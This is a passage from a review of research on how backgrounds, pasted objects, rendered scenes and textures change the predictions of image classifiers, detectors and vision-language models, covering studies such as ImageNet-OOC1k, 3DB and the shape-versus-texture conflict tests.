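To change the cue while keeping the scene, Neuhaus and colleagues steered an image generator to add graffiti, a jet of water, a flag or a label to a real photograph while staying close to the original. The robust ResNet-50 then predicted "freight car", "fireboat", "flagpole" or "hard disc", respectively.

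In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) also removed cues. They strengthened or erased the sand in photographs of fiddler crabs and the dry grass in photographs of prairie chickens. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly. In another test, they altered the surface of the water around a fireboat and around an alligator until the classifier labelled the images "great white shark". The boat and the alligator were still visible, and no part of a shark had appeared.

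These edits show that some version of a cue works in pictures of other things, but they cannot show that the cue has the same strength everywhere. Both methods search for changes that increase the cue's contribution to the logit, and the one Neuhaus and colleagues used also directly increases the class probability. If a scene weakens the cue, the search can compensate by generating a stronger version. A test of context would need the same version of the cue in every picture.

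Another approach is to redraw each cue many times without using the model under test. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from questions about photographs that the vision-language model GPT-4o had answered wrongly. An umbrella, for example, can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy even when the photograph shows sunshine. People confirmed 194 suspected cues. For each one, the researchers generated ten new images with the cue and ten without, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models. More than a third of the suspected cues therefore did not have an effect that large when redrawn.

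GPT-4o answered 15% of the original questions correctly, 47% of those about redrawn images with the cue, and 83% of ordinary questions from the same sources. The cues seem to have lost part of their effect in the redrawn images. Selection explains some of the improvement, because the original questions were chosen from GPT-4o's own mistakes, and Yang and colleagues add that the redrawn images are simpler. The other 14 models also did better on the redrawn images, by 2 to 21 percentage points. Selection should affect their results less, though models often make the same mistakes.

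Even when a scene seems to matter, it can be hard to tell which part of it is responsible. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that proposes a cue, generates and edits images to test it, and then checks its conclusion on new images with and without the cue. In one run, the agent concluded that a model recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. The check contradicted this, because the highest scores went to images in which a child was interacting with the bear. Comparing only classrooms with other rooms would have made the first conclusion look correct. Similarly, an effect attributed to "in a market" could come from how sharp the background is.

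### One flower in many scenes

Researchers could now repeat the flower test with much better control. The flower would have to be identical in every picture, down to its pixels and its size. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes cutting out objects and pasting each onto every background at one fixed size. The test also includes each object on flat grey, which for the flower would show its effect without any scene. Alternatively, a generator can paint a new scene around a fixed object. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), the generator FLUX.1-Fill repaints everything outside the object's outline, once for each of four prompts. That paper uses the technique to make training data, but it would also have kept MaungMaung and colleagues' flower from changing between the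 beach and the market.

Each picture also needs a copy without the flower, so that we can measure how much the flower adds to the hummingbird logit (Δ). Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure cues with such pairs and discard any in which the edit failed, left visible traces or altered the rest of the picture. They also keep only images in which Δ exceeds a threshold, because they want to trace a cue's influence through the layers of a network. A study of context would have to drop this threshold, since it would exclude the scenes in which the cue has little or no effect.

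If the flower stays the same in every scene, a constant Δ with varying labels suggests competition, while a Δ that varies between scenes suggests an interaction. Adding flowers that a generator redraws in each scene would test the third explanation. If Δ varies only for the redrawn flowers, the cue itself was changing.

Some of the measured effect may come from the editing itself. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, account for this in vision-language models by subtracting the error rate under a non-misleading control condition. In two models, they also found that placebo edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing an object did. For the flower, a suitable placebo would be a green leaf with the same outline in the same place.

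Colour edits also need checking. A test of the red flower should change the flower's colour but not its structure or the background. The tool in *Recolour What Matters* (2026) aims to make this kind of edit to a single object. But *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) found that an edit can produce the right colour and still have other faults. Among GPT-Image-2 outputs that met the threshold for the requested colour, 12.5% scored low on preserving the rest of the picture and 17.7% scored low on confining the change to the right place.

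MaungMaung and colleagues selected their reference photographs with the same four classifiers that they then tested. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* avoids this overlap by choosing the hardest combination of object and background with half of its classifiers and measuring the effect on the other half.

Finally, each kind of scene needs many examples, because Δ will differ from one garden to the next. If the standard deviation of Δ within each kind of scene is as large as the difference in average Δ that we want to detect between gardens and markets, we would need about 17 gardens and 17 markets for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level.

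## Objects cut out and placed in scenes where they do not belong

An object cut out of one photograph and pasted into others looks the same in every scene, which may not have been true of the generated flower. Researchers have mostly pasted in objects that the model is supposed to recognise, such as an elephant, to see whether it still does, though some paste in an object to cause a chosen error. A scene that stops a model from recognising an elephant causes an error, but a bird feeder is not part of the class "hummingbird", so a scene that stops it from triggering that label prevents one.

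### The elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various places in a photograph of a living room. Both photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday images with the objects outlined. The detector missed the elephant in many positions, and in one it reported a chair there instead. Elsewhere in the room, it stopped detecting a cup and a book and relabelled a chair as a couch.

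They then repeated the test with random pairs of photographs, copying only the pixels inside the object's outline. In 29 pictures, they moved the pasted object in steps of five pixels and checked whether the detector still found everything else. They matched the boxes from before and after the pasting, allowing only matches within a class, and computed a score:

match score = total overlap of the matched boxes / max(boxes after − 1, boxes before)

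The overlap of two boxes ranges from 0 to 1, so a score of 1 means nothing changed. Subtracting 1 accounts for the pasted object's own box. A position counts as affected if its score is below a threshold, and the table gives the percentage of affected positions at each of five thresholds.

| Positions included | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 | 75.6 |
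| All, with matches allowed between classes | 6.6 | 15.9 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 3.1 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 | 51.3 |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 2.4 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 | 22.4 |

At a threshold of 0.5, excluding positions where the elephant or other pasted object hides part of something lowers the share from 20.6% to 4.5%, so most of the disturbance came from occlusion. The strictest thresholds also count boxes that shifted only slightly.

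The remaining 4.5% is harder to explain. Detectors discard a box that overlaps a higher-scoring one, so hiding one object can bring back a discarded box, and such changes can spread across the picture. But this explanation works only if the pasted object hides something.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that detectors mix features of an object with features of its surroundings. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". The researchers blacked out everything outside the cat's bounding box, and the label stayed "zebra". When they also blacked out the parts of the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". The cat's pixels never changed, so the surroundings affected the label, either by interacting with the cat's features or by competing with them.

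Pasting itself could also cause the errors. A cut-out object has abrupt edges that the detector may never have encountered in training, which Rosenfeld and colleagues list as a possible explanation. Errors persisted when they copied objects to new places within the same photograph. For example, the detector labelled a cow's foot near a television as a "remote". Unfamiliar combinations of objects therefore can't explain all the errors, but these copies also had cut edges, so the test doesn't rule out pasting as a cause.

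Newer detectors also have trouble with objects pasted into new scenes, but they are more likely to miss the object than to mislabel it. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five of them in *ContextShift*. When they moved an object within its own photograph and filled the hole it left, the detectors kept about 94% of their usual score on average. When they pasted objects into new scenes, the detectors missed between 90% and 227% more objects than before, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. In the least compatible scenes, the share of objects for which the detector proposed any suitable box, however uncertain, fell by 22.5%. Where it still proposed one, its confidence fell by only 3.3%.

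### A million composites and a measure of distance

Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k to measure how well an object fits its background, rather than only whether it belongs there. In its pictures, the object and background range from closely related to unrelated.

Bersch and colleagues started from ImageNet test photographs with outlined objects. To make each background, a person selected the object, used an inpainting program to replace it with plausible scenery, and repeated this if traces remained. This produced 1,137 empty backgrounds. The outlines also supplied 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. They pasted up to four objects of every class onto each of 260 backgrounds, at random positions and within a fixed range of sizes, which gave 953,862 composites.

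Each background keeps the class of the object that used to be in it, and the distance between a pasted object and a background is the distance between their two classes. It comes from a classifier's final layer, where uᵢ is the list of weights for class i:

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so a smaller angle means a shorter distance. Bersch and colleagues computed it for ten classifiers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the classes from nearest to farthest. The nearest neighbours of "hen" are other birds, and those of "coral reef" are sea creatures.

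All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points (mean 14.5) between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest. The models included convolutional networks, transformers and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. An earlier comparison, *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, found that backgrounds had almost no influence on deeper networks, but that does not seem to hold here.

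Competition between classes could produce this decline without any interaction. As a simplified example, suppose that all weight lists have length 1, and that a farmyard from which someone removed a hen still adds features of size β in the direction of the "hen" weights. The "hen" logit then rises by β, and the logit of a pasted object's class rises by β times the cosine. The object's lead over "hen" changes by

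β × cosine − β = −β × (1 − cosine) = −β × D

With β = 5, an object at distance 0.4 loses 2 units of its lead, and one at distance 1 loses 5. In this calculation, the object contributes the same amount in both cases. Its actual contribution may also shrink, but Bersch and colleagues report only accuracy, not the logits that would show this.

### What the backgrounds do on their own

Bersch and colleagues also ran the models on the empty scenes. Six representative models named the missing object in 13.3% of them on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Across all 35 models, the missing object's class was among the top five answers in up to about 40% of scenes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, compared with 2.9% expected by chance.

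The ImageNet-OOC1k result most relevant to misleading cues is that the whole scene acts as a harmful spurious feature, with a trigger rate of 13.3%. Traces of inpainting could account for some of that, although people inspected every scene.

A natural background also helped the models recognize the objects. Against plain black, plain white or noise, the six models were roughly 12 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the original photographs.

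### Backgrounds that reverse the trend

Accuracy declines with distance on average, but not for every background. Bersch and colleagues used five of the models to compute the rank correlation between distance and accuracy for each of the 260 backgrounds. It was zero or negative for 184 and positive for 76, including 25 where it was above 0.5. A positive correlation means that models tended to do better with objects from more distant classes. Bersch and colleagues call this facilitation, but it doesn't mean that these backgrounds help more than a plain one would.

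Most backgrounds with a strong decline were nature scenes, while roads, rooms and other human surroundings more often showed the reverse. One proposed reason is that nature scenes create stronger expectations about what belongs in them. The objects came from the same 918 classes for both kinds of background, so the choice of classes can't explain the difference.

The measure may be part of the reason, because it compares the pasted object with the missing object and not with the scene. A tractor is probably far from "hen" by this measure, but it would fit in a farmyard. Rooms and streets hold many unrelated kinds of things, so distance from the missing object may be a poor guide to what fits there. Similar objects can also be confused with each other. If we paste one bird into another bird's scene, the scene supports the missing bird, which already looks much like the pasted one.

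In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, too, a background's effect on accuracy depended heavily on the object placed on it. Relative to flat grey, a background of buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 percentage points, while clouds lowered it by only 4. For trucks, buildings lowered accuracy by 6.5 points and the sea by 21. Accuracy on dogs fell by at most about 2 points on any background. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these drops, because buildings lowered accuracy on airplanes more than the sea did on trucks, even though 37% of COCO's airplane photographs also show a building and only 2% of its truck photographs show the sea.

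### Other ways to measure distance

The steady decline depends on how we define distance. Bersch and colleagues took the distances from models that they then tested, so they first checked whether this had caused the decline. Models from families not used to measure distance still lost 13.3 points, compared with 15.4 for those from families that were used. They also trained new final layers on three networks that had learned their features without labels. Distances from these layers gave declines of 8.1, 10.2 and 12.5 points.

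Other definitions of the distance between classes gave different curves, in which accuracy first fell and then rose. One definition used one of the same three networks to measure how similar the pictures of two classes look, and accuracy rose to about 2 points above its starting value. The others used CLIP's text embeddings of the class names and the number of steps between classes in the WordNet dictionary.

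So accuracy declines steadily with distance only when distance reflects how classifiers separate the classes. The simplified example, in which the loss is proportional to that distance, suggests why. It also makes the finding a little less surprising, because a model is more likely to confuse a scene's evidence with evidence for an object when the two classes have similar weights, whatever a person would think of the combination.

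Zlotnikov and colleagues measured compatibility between the object and the scene itself, by how often they occur together:

compatibility = log[P(object and scene) / (P(object) × P(scene))] / −log P(object and scene)

The value is 0 if the object and scene occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. For a pizza, it is 0.87 in a pizzeria, about 0 in an indoor pub and −0.18 in a Zen garden. Detectors did best when the value was in the middle of the range. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that very typical scenes create precise expectations about lighting, size and position, which a pasted object then violates. But unedited photographs showed the same pattern more weakly, so pasting can't be the only cause. Another possible cause is that objects in their most typical scenes are smaller or more crowded.

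### Whether the cut edges are to blame

Every composite in ImageNet-OOC1k has a pasted object, whether its background is near or far. If the pasted edges reduced accuracy equally at every distance, they would lower the whole curve without changing its slope. Pasting can explain the decline only if the edges, or some other effect of pasting, get worse with distance.

To test this, Bersch and colleagues measured 18 properties of the composites, such as the object's size, position and outline. None had a correlation with distance rank above 0.027 in either direction. When they controlled for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out, the decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained clear in all 35 models. Most of the reduction came from adjusting for the difficulty of the cut-outs, presumably because some of the harder ones belong to classes that are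 far from nearly everything. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, accounting for jumps in brightness and colour across the object's edge barely changed the slope, from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks.

A more direct test is to paste each object back into its own photograph. The scene stays the same, so any change in a classifier's answers must come from the pasting. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* uses this test to screen classifiers. On new photographs, 14 of 20 classifiers passed, meaning their number of correct answers changed by at most 8 out of 800. For these 14, accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings of object and background and 43.7% with the hardest pairing. The drop was about the same size when the object's edge was blurred or trimmed by a pixel. However, the test counts only the net change, so it can miss new errors that are offset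 by new correct answers.

Cut edges therefore don't seem to explain why accuracy is lower on some backgrounds than on others. They may still lower accuracy on every background, so we shouldn't attribute all of the difference in accuracy between original photographs and composites to context.

### Objects that the patches register and the answer loses

Bersch and colleagues investigated why a model gives the wrong answer when the object is in plain view. They studied ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides an image into 196 patches and bases its answer on a separate summary token that gathers information from them. The researchers also applied the final classifier to each patch to see which class it would predict there.

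Bersch and colleagues examined 75,000 composites, and the model was right on 57.2% of them. In another 14.1%, or about a third of the errors, at least 20 patches gave the correct label for the pasted object but the model's final answer was wrong. Bersch and colleagues call these cases "found-but-lost". On average, about 54 patches gave the correct label in these cases, compared with 142 in clear successes and 3 or 4 when the model failed to detect the object at all.

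A cut-out covers only about 10% of the picture on average (roughly 20 patches), so many of the patches classified as the object must lie on the background. This fits Karjauv's finding that background patches absorb information about the object. When the model clearly succeeds, the object's class spreads over most of the picture. When the model finds the object but then loses it, the spread stops partway. The summary token also moves towards the object's class until the second-to-last layer, then moves away from it in the last.

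To see whether these errors were recoverable, Bersch and colleagues replaced the model's answer with its second choice when the two logits were within 1 of each other, the second choice's patches formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were far apart. This corrected 4,277 of the found-but-lost cases and spoiled 456 correct answers. It also fixed some other errors, and overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. That gain is probably too high an estimate, because they chose the thresholds on the same pictures they used to measure it. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points.

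Found-but-lost cases explain little of the decline with distance, because their share changes only modestly. Most of the decline comes from composites in which hardly any patches name the object. In those composites, the scene may have weakened the network's evidence for the object as well as supporting a rival, but counting patches can't separate these two effects.

### From an elephant to a feeder

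Misleading cues also compete with the scene, because the final layer adds up evidence for "hummingbird" in the same way whether it comes from a bird or a feeder. If a feeder provides less evidence than a bird, an unsuitable scene should outweigh it more easily. A feeder should also lead the model to predict "hummingbird" more often in scenes that are themselves evidence for birds.

The sizes of these effects don't apply to feeders. A 14.5-point fall in accuracy on true objects is a poor guide to how far a feeder's trigger rate would fall, because that depends on how strong the feeder is and how close its rivals are. Pasting an object back into its own photograph would work as a check for feeders too.

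### People in the same test

People also have trouble with objects in the wrong scene. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, marked the position of an object, showed the picture for a fifth of a second and asked people to type one word for the object. Some pictures were intact photographs. In others, the researchers had pasted the object into a different photograph, which either matched its class or didn't, or had removed everything outside a box around it. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, give the human accuracy for four object sizes, in percent:

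| Width of object (degrees of visual angle) | Original photograph | Pasted, matching scene | Pasted, mismatched scene | Object in its box only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| 1.75–2.25 | 66.8 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| 3.5–4.5 | 78.9 | 66.0 | 38.8 | 62.0 |
| 7–9 | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |

At every object size, accuracy was lower with a mismatched scene than with almost no scene. But pasting lowered accuracy even when the scene matched, from 88.7% to 70.7% for the largest objects, which is below the result for the object in its box. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unnatural edges and wrong relative sizes may be responsible. It is therefore fairer to compare objects pasted into matched and mismatched scenes, and by that comparison a mismatched scene lowers accuracy by 12 to 27 percentage points.

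Bomatter and colleagues ran several models on the same pictures. Their own model, which processes the object and its surroundings separately before combining them, lost 21 to 40 points between matching and mismatched scenes. Faster R-CNN, an older detector that they adapted to the task, lost 5 to 14. People were more sensitive to the scene than Faster R-CNN but less sensitive than Bomatter and colleagues' model. Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because people could type any word while the models chose from 55 classes. In rendered rooms, people also did worse when an object floated in the air or stood in an unlikely place.

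*Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* reports that VGG-16's accuracy fell 27 points when objects were moved to mismatched scenes, such as a hatchet from a forest to a supermarket. In two earlier experiments with the same scenes, people's accuracy fell 13 and 14 points. *ORIC* (2025) found that vision-language models also make more errors when an object does not match its scene.

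## A coffee mug rendered with other surroundings, contents and surfaces

Pasting an object into a new scene leaves its pixels unchanged, but the object then has cut edges and the lighting of its original photograph. A 3D renderer avoids both problems by computing the whole picture from a description of the scene, which lists the object's surface (a mesh of small polygons), its material, the lights and the camera. To change one factor, researchers edit one entry in the description and render the picture again.

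A renderer can change one factor and keep everything else the same, which photographs and image generators can't guarantee. That was the difficulty with the feeder photographs and with MaungMaung and colleagues' flower. Renderers can also produce every combination of factors. The 3D Shapes collection has 480,000 pictures of a simple object in a room, one for each combination of floor colour, wall colour and the object's colour, size, shape and orientation. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses it to train networks on tasks with known rules. In one task, the wall determines which factor's colour decides the answer. Such a task is a good test of a method for measuring context dependence, because we know roughly what the method should find.

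A mug's pixels can change even when its description stays the same. A glossy mug reflects its surroundings, so moving it from a field to a kitchen also changes its style slightly. Rendered pictures can also contain traces that reveal an edit. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026), a test with altered shadows and reflections, therefore matched the size of the altered area and the strength of the change across different kinds of edit.

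### The mug in 408 environments

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) introduced software that places 3D objects in scenes, varies the factors a user chooses and records a model's predictions. They demonstrated it on a ResNet-18, an old and small ImageNet classifier with 69.8% accuracy, so the effect sizes are a poor guide to current models.

Their backgrounds are panoramic photographs that record the brightness in every direction, so the renderer can light each object with the scene's own light. They first placed objects from 16 classes in 20 of these environments, at random positions, angles and sizes. Average accuracy in "gray pier" was one fifth of that in "factory yard". The background mattered much more for an orange and a lemon than for a tennis ball.

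Leclerc and colleagues then rendered a single coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier was least accurate in environments tagged "indoor", "city" or "building" and most accurate in those tagged "skies", "field" or "mountain". This is the opposite of what we might expect from a classifier that uses context, since people usually photograph mugs indoors. The researchers think clutter is the reason. They measured a background's complexity by running an edge-detection filter over it and averaging the resulting pixel values, and the classifier made more mistakes on more complex backgrounds.

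Clutter could have this effect because a room contains many objects with ImageNet classes of their own, which compete with the mug for the label. But some of the wrong labels were for objects that weren't in the picture. The second most common label was "birdhouse" when the mug was at a pond and "traffic light" when it was on a sidewalk. The scene seems to have acted as a spurious feature, though the mug's shape may have contributed to the "birdhouse" label, since it could pass for a small birdhouse.

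Background complexity can't be the whole explanation. On plain white, which has no edges, the classifier recognised the mug in only 13.4% of pictures, even in an easy pose, compared with 42% of ImageNet's own photographs of mugs. Bersch and colleagues also found that plain backgrounds were worse than natural ones. With a rate this low, the mug seems to have been a borderline case for the classifier, so small changes in the scene could easily change its label.

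### An orange that fails in the mountains

Leclerc and colleagues also varied two factors together. At a zoom factor of 2, the classifier was generally very accurate on the orange, but it failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain environment. Because the failure comes from the combination of zoom and scene, varying only the zoom would probably have made a factor of 2 look safe, and varying only the scene at another zoom could have missed the failure.

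This does not prove that zoom and scene interact in the logits, because competition alone would explain the result if the mountains lowered the orange's lead over its best rival by the same amount at every zoom. The evidence for an interaction would be much stronger if another zoom worked better than 2 in the mountains but worse than 2 elsewhere.

A more recent project measures the lead itself. Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, collected 2,618 3D objects from 560 ImageNet classes and tested 20 classifiers on objects from 100 of the classes. For each object, they rendered 5,000 combinations of nine factors: the background's hue and saturation, four properties of the camera position and three of the light. For each picture, they computed

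lead = logit of the correct class − highest logit among all other classes

They then fitted a formula with a term for each factor, each factor's square and each product of two factors. A product term measures how much one factor's effect depends on another. In the simpler version without squares and products, the camera's distance had the largest average effect, and lighting had little effect. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, two networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, differed markedly in how they responded to the background's saturation and the strength of the light.

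The backgrounds in this project are plain colours, so the results can't explain why the mug did badly indoors. The product terms also need careful interpretation, because the strongest rival can change from one picture to the next. If it does, the lead can show an interaction even when each logit is a simple sum of separate effects.

### Coffee, water and milk

The ResNet-18 did worse on the mug when its inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the ResNet-18 was using coffee as evidence of a mug. If so, coffee is a spurious feature of the class "coffee mug", and the mug is part of the coffee's context.

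The mug was rendered in a virtual studio with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, from viewpoints that showed the inside. The predicted label stayed the same across all mixtures for only 20.7% of viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was the most likely prediction when the mug contained coffee. Adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket", and adding milk shifted them towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

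For each viewpoint, the mug, the room and the camera stayed the same, so the liquid must have caused the changes. The 20.7% figure is harder to interpret because a viewpoint counts as unstable if a single mixture changes the label, so testing more mixtures would tend to lower the figure. Labels also change easily when a classifier is as unsure as this one was about the mug. The direction of the shifts is better evidence that coffee in particular supports the label "coffee mug". But every picture contained the mug, so the experiment can't show whether coffee alone triggers the class, as a harmful spurious feature would. Rendering the same coffee in a glass or a soup bowl would test that.

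To test whether such results carry over to real objects, Leclerc and colleagues built a 3D model of a real studio. For each of several objects, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated and photographed these in the studio, using a phone app that laid the rendering over the camera's view. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. Chance agreement would be 50%, since half of the chosen renderings were right. Agreement was higher for the bowl, the mug and the sandal than for metal objects such as the hammer, perhaps because reflections are hard to model. The check covered only an object's position and angle in one room, not the liquids or the 408 environments.

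### Elephant skin on a cat

A renderer can also change an object's surface without changing its shape. The best-known test of this kind of style change is older than 3DB and uses edited photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and recorded which class people and convolutional networks (CNNs) chose.

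They made these images with style transfer, which adjusts a picture until it meets two conditions inside a trained network. The network's features must resemble those of the cat photograph at each position, which preserves the cat's contours. The way features occur together must resemble the elephant skin, as measured by

Gᵢⱼ = sum over all positions p of Fᵢ(p) × Fⱼ(p)

Here Fᵢ(p) is the strength of feature i at position p. The sum records which features occur together but not where, so it describes texture and contains little information about shape.

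Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images this way from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 classes. They used only source photographs that all four tested networks recognised. Their score counts only answers that match one of the two sources:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Training could reverse the networks' preference for texture. A ResNet-50 scored 81% after training on ImageNet pictures that the researchers had repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class.

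Leclerc and colleagues repeated the test in 3D. They covered everyday objects, including a mug, a teapot and a banana, with the skins of seven animals and rendered them in various poses. This kept each object's shape the same and the skin out of the background. On pictures that the ResNet-18 had labelled correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90 to 95%, whichever skin they used. The labels matched the skin more often than the object. Because these pictures were all labelled correctly at first, any change could only lower accuracy. Part of the fall may therefore have little to do with animals, and testing the mug with a different china glaze would have shown how much.

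The exception was a pitcher, which the classifier most often labelled "vase" whatever its skin. That label is wrong but fits the pitcher's shape. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that the classifier had to learn the shape of vases because their surfaces vary so much in the training photographs. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) also reports that how often models classify by shape rather than texture differs greatly between object categories. The backpack that kept its label in a red flower's style may be another object that classifiers recognise mainly by shape.

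### Challenges to the conflict test

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* raises three objections to the images and the procedure. The elephant skin is not pure texture, because it also includes colour and pieces of contour. It covers the background too, so it fills more of the picture than the object does. Finally, people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape. The 3DB version avoids the background problem, but its skins still include their own colours.

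The researchers instead ran the same kind of test they had used to compare colour with local shape. This time they smoothed away texture with a filter, and they shuffled large squares of a picture to disrupt global shape or small ones to disrupt local shape. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

| Observer | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
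|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

Removing local shape hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than removing texture did. But the edits were unequal, which probably explains some of the gap. By the researchers' own measures, shuffling small squares of the image left about 18% of the shape, while a filter with nearly the same settings as the one used in the test left about 52% of the texture. Networks trained on satellite images depended much more on texture, so the type of picture matters too.

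Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question whether the conflict images show two recognisable cues. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When CNNs could choose from all ImageNet classes, their top answer matched the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. The shape bias score excludes those answers, so a network that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 8% and 2%.

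In the replacement test, each picture shows only a shape or only a texture. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct class in the network's list of answers. For a ResNet-50, texture's share of the total sensitivity was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new test measures something somewhat different, which is how well each cue works alone, in classes chosen for having a clear shape or a clear texture. A network could use both cues equally well in separate pictures and still follow the texture when they disagree.

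A network's shape bias can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, avoid this problem by using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, arranged for instance as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets a point only if it names both animals. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly raises shape bias, had little or no effect on this score. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a model of the same size trained on images paired with text, scored 77.8%, although the two have almost the same ImageNet accuracy.

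The anagrams also give unusually direct evidence of interaction. A model that scored each patch separately would give both pictures in a pair the same logits, so it could not classify both correctly, and BagNets scored close to chance. A model that classifies both correctly must therefore treat the same patch differently depending on what surrounds it, which competition can't explain.

### Texture and shape in newer models

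*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture in a new set of images whose shape and texture conflict, and that adding guidance from language during training shifts them towards shape.

Vision-language models start out closer to people in their reliance on shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models on the original conflict images and found shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8% when the models chose from a list of classes. Rewording the question moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% on the same images, so a cue's influence can depend on the question as well as the image.

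Changing a prompt's wording does not reliably control which cue a model follows in every case. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested current models on seven other conflicts between visual cues. One conflict combines the coarse, blurry content of one picture with the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse content in 79.5% of cases, InternVL3.5-8B in 60.4% and Gemma-4-12B in 44.1%. In the four models they examined most closely, prompts to follow either the coarse content or the fine detail raised the chosen cue's share to at most 67.5%. When the conflict was between an object and a word written over it, a prompt could make the same models follow the word more than 98% of the time.

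Vision-language models also have trouble recognising the same shape when its surface changes. Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025), in *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed models an irregular shape and asked which of three other panels contained the same one. The table gives percentage accuracy for unrotated shapes. Guessing would give 33%, and people scored 100% throughout.

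| Model | White shape on black | Black shape, textured background | Textured shape, textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97 | 90 | 73 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 99 | 91 | 84 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 94 | 74 | 67 |

These models are old, but the table separates context from style fairly well. Between the second and third columns of results, the background stays textured and only the shape's surface changes, which lowered scores by 7 to 17 points. Part of that loss may come from contrast, since a textured shape is harder to pick out from a textured background than a black one is. A small network the researchers trained for this task scored 100% in every condition, so the images contained enough information to do it.

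### What a new surface changes

Wrapping a mug in zebra skin removes the surface that mugs usually have and adds evidence for "zebra". The 90 to 95% fall in 3DB combines the two effects. To separate them, we could render the mug a third time with a surface that the classifier doesn't associate with any class. A fall in the "coffee mug" logit on this neutral surface would show how much the original surface had contributed. If the logit fell no further with zebra skin, the remaining errors would come from competition from "zebra".

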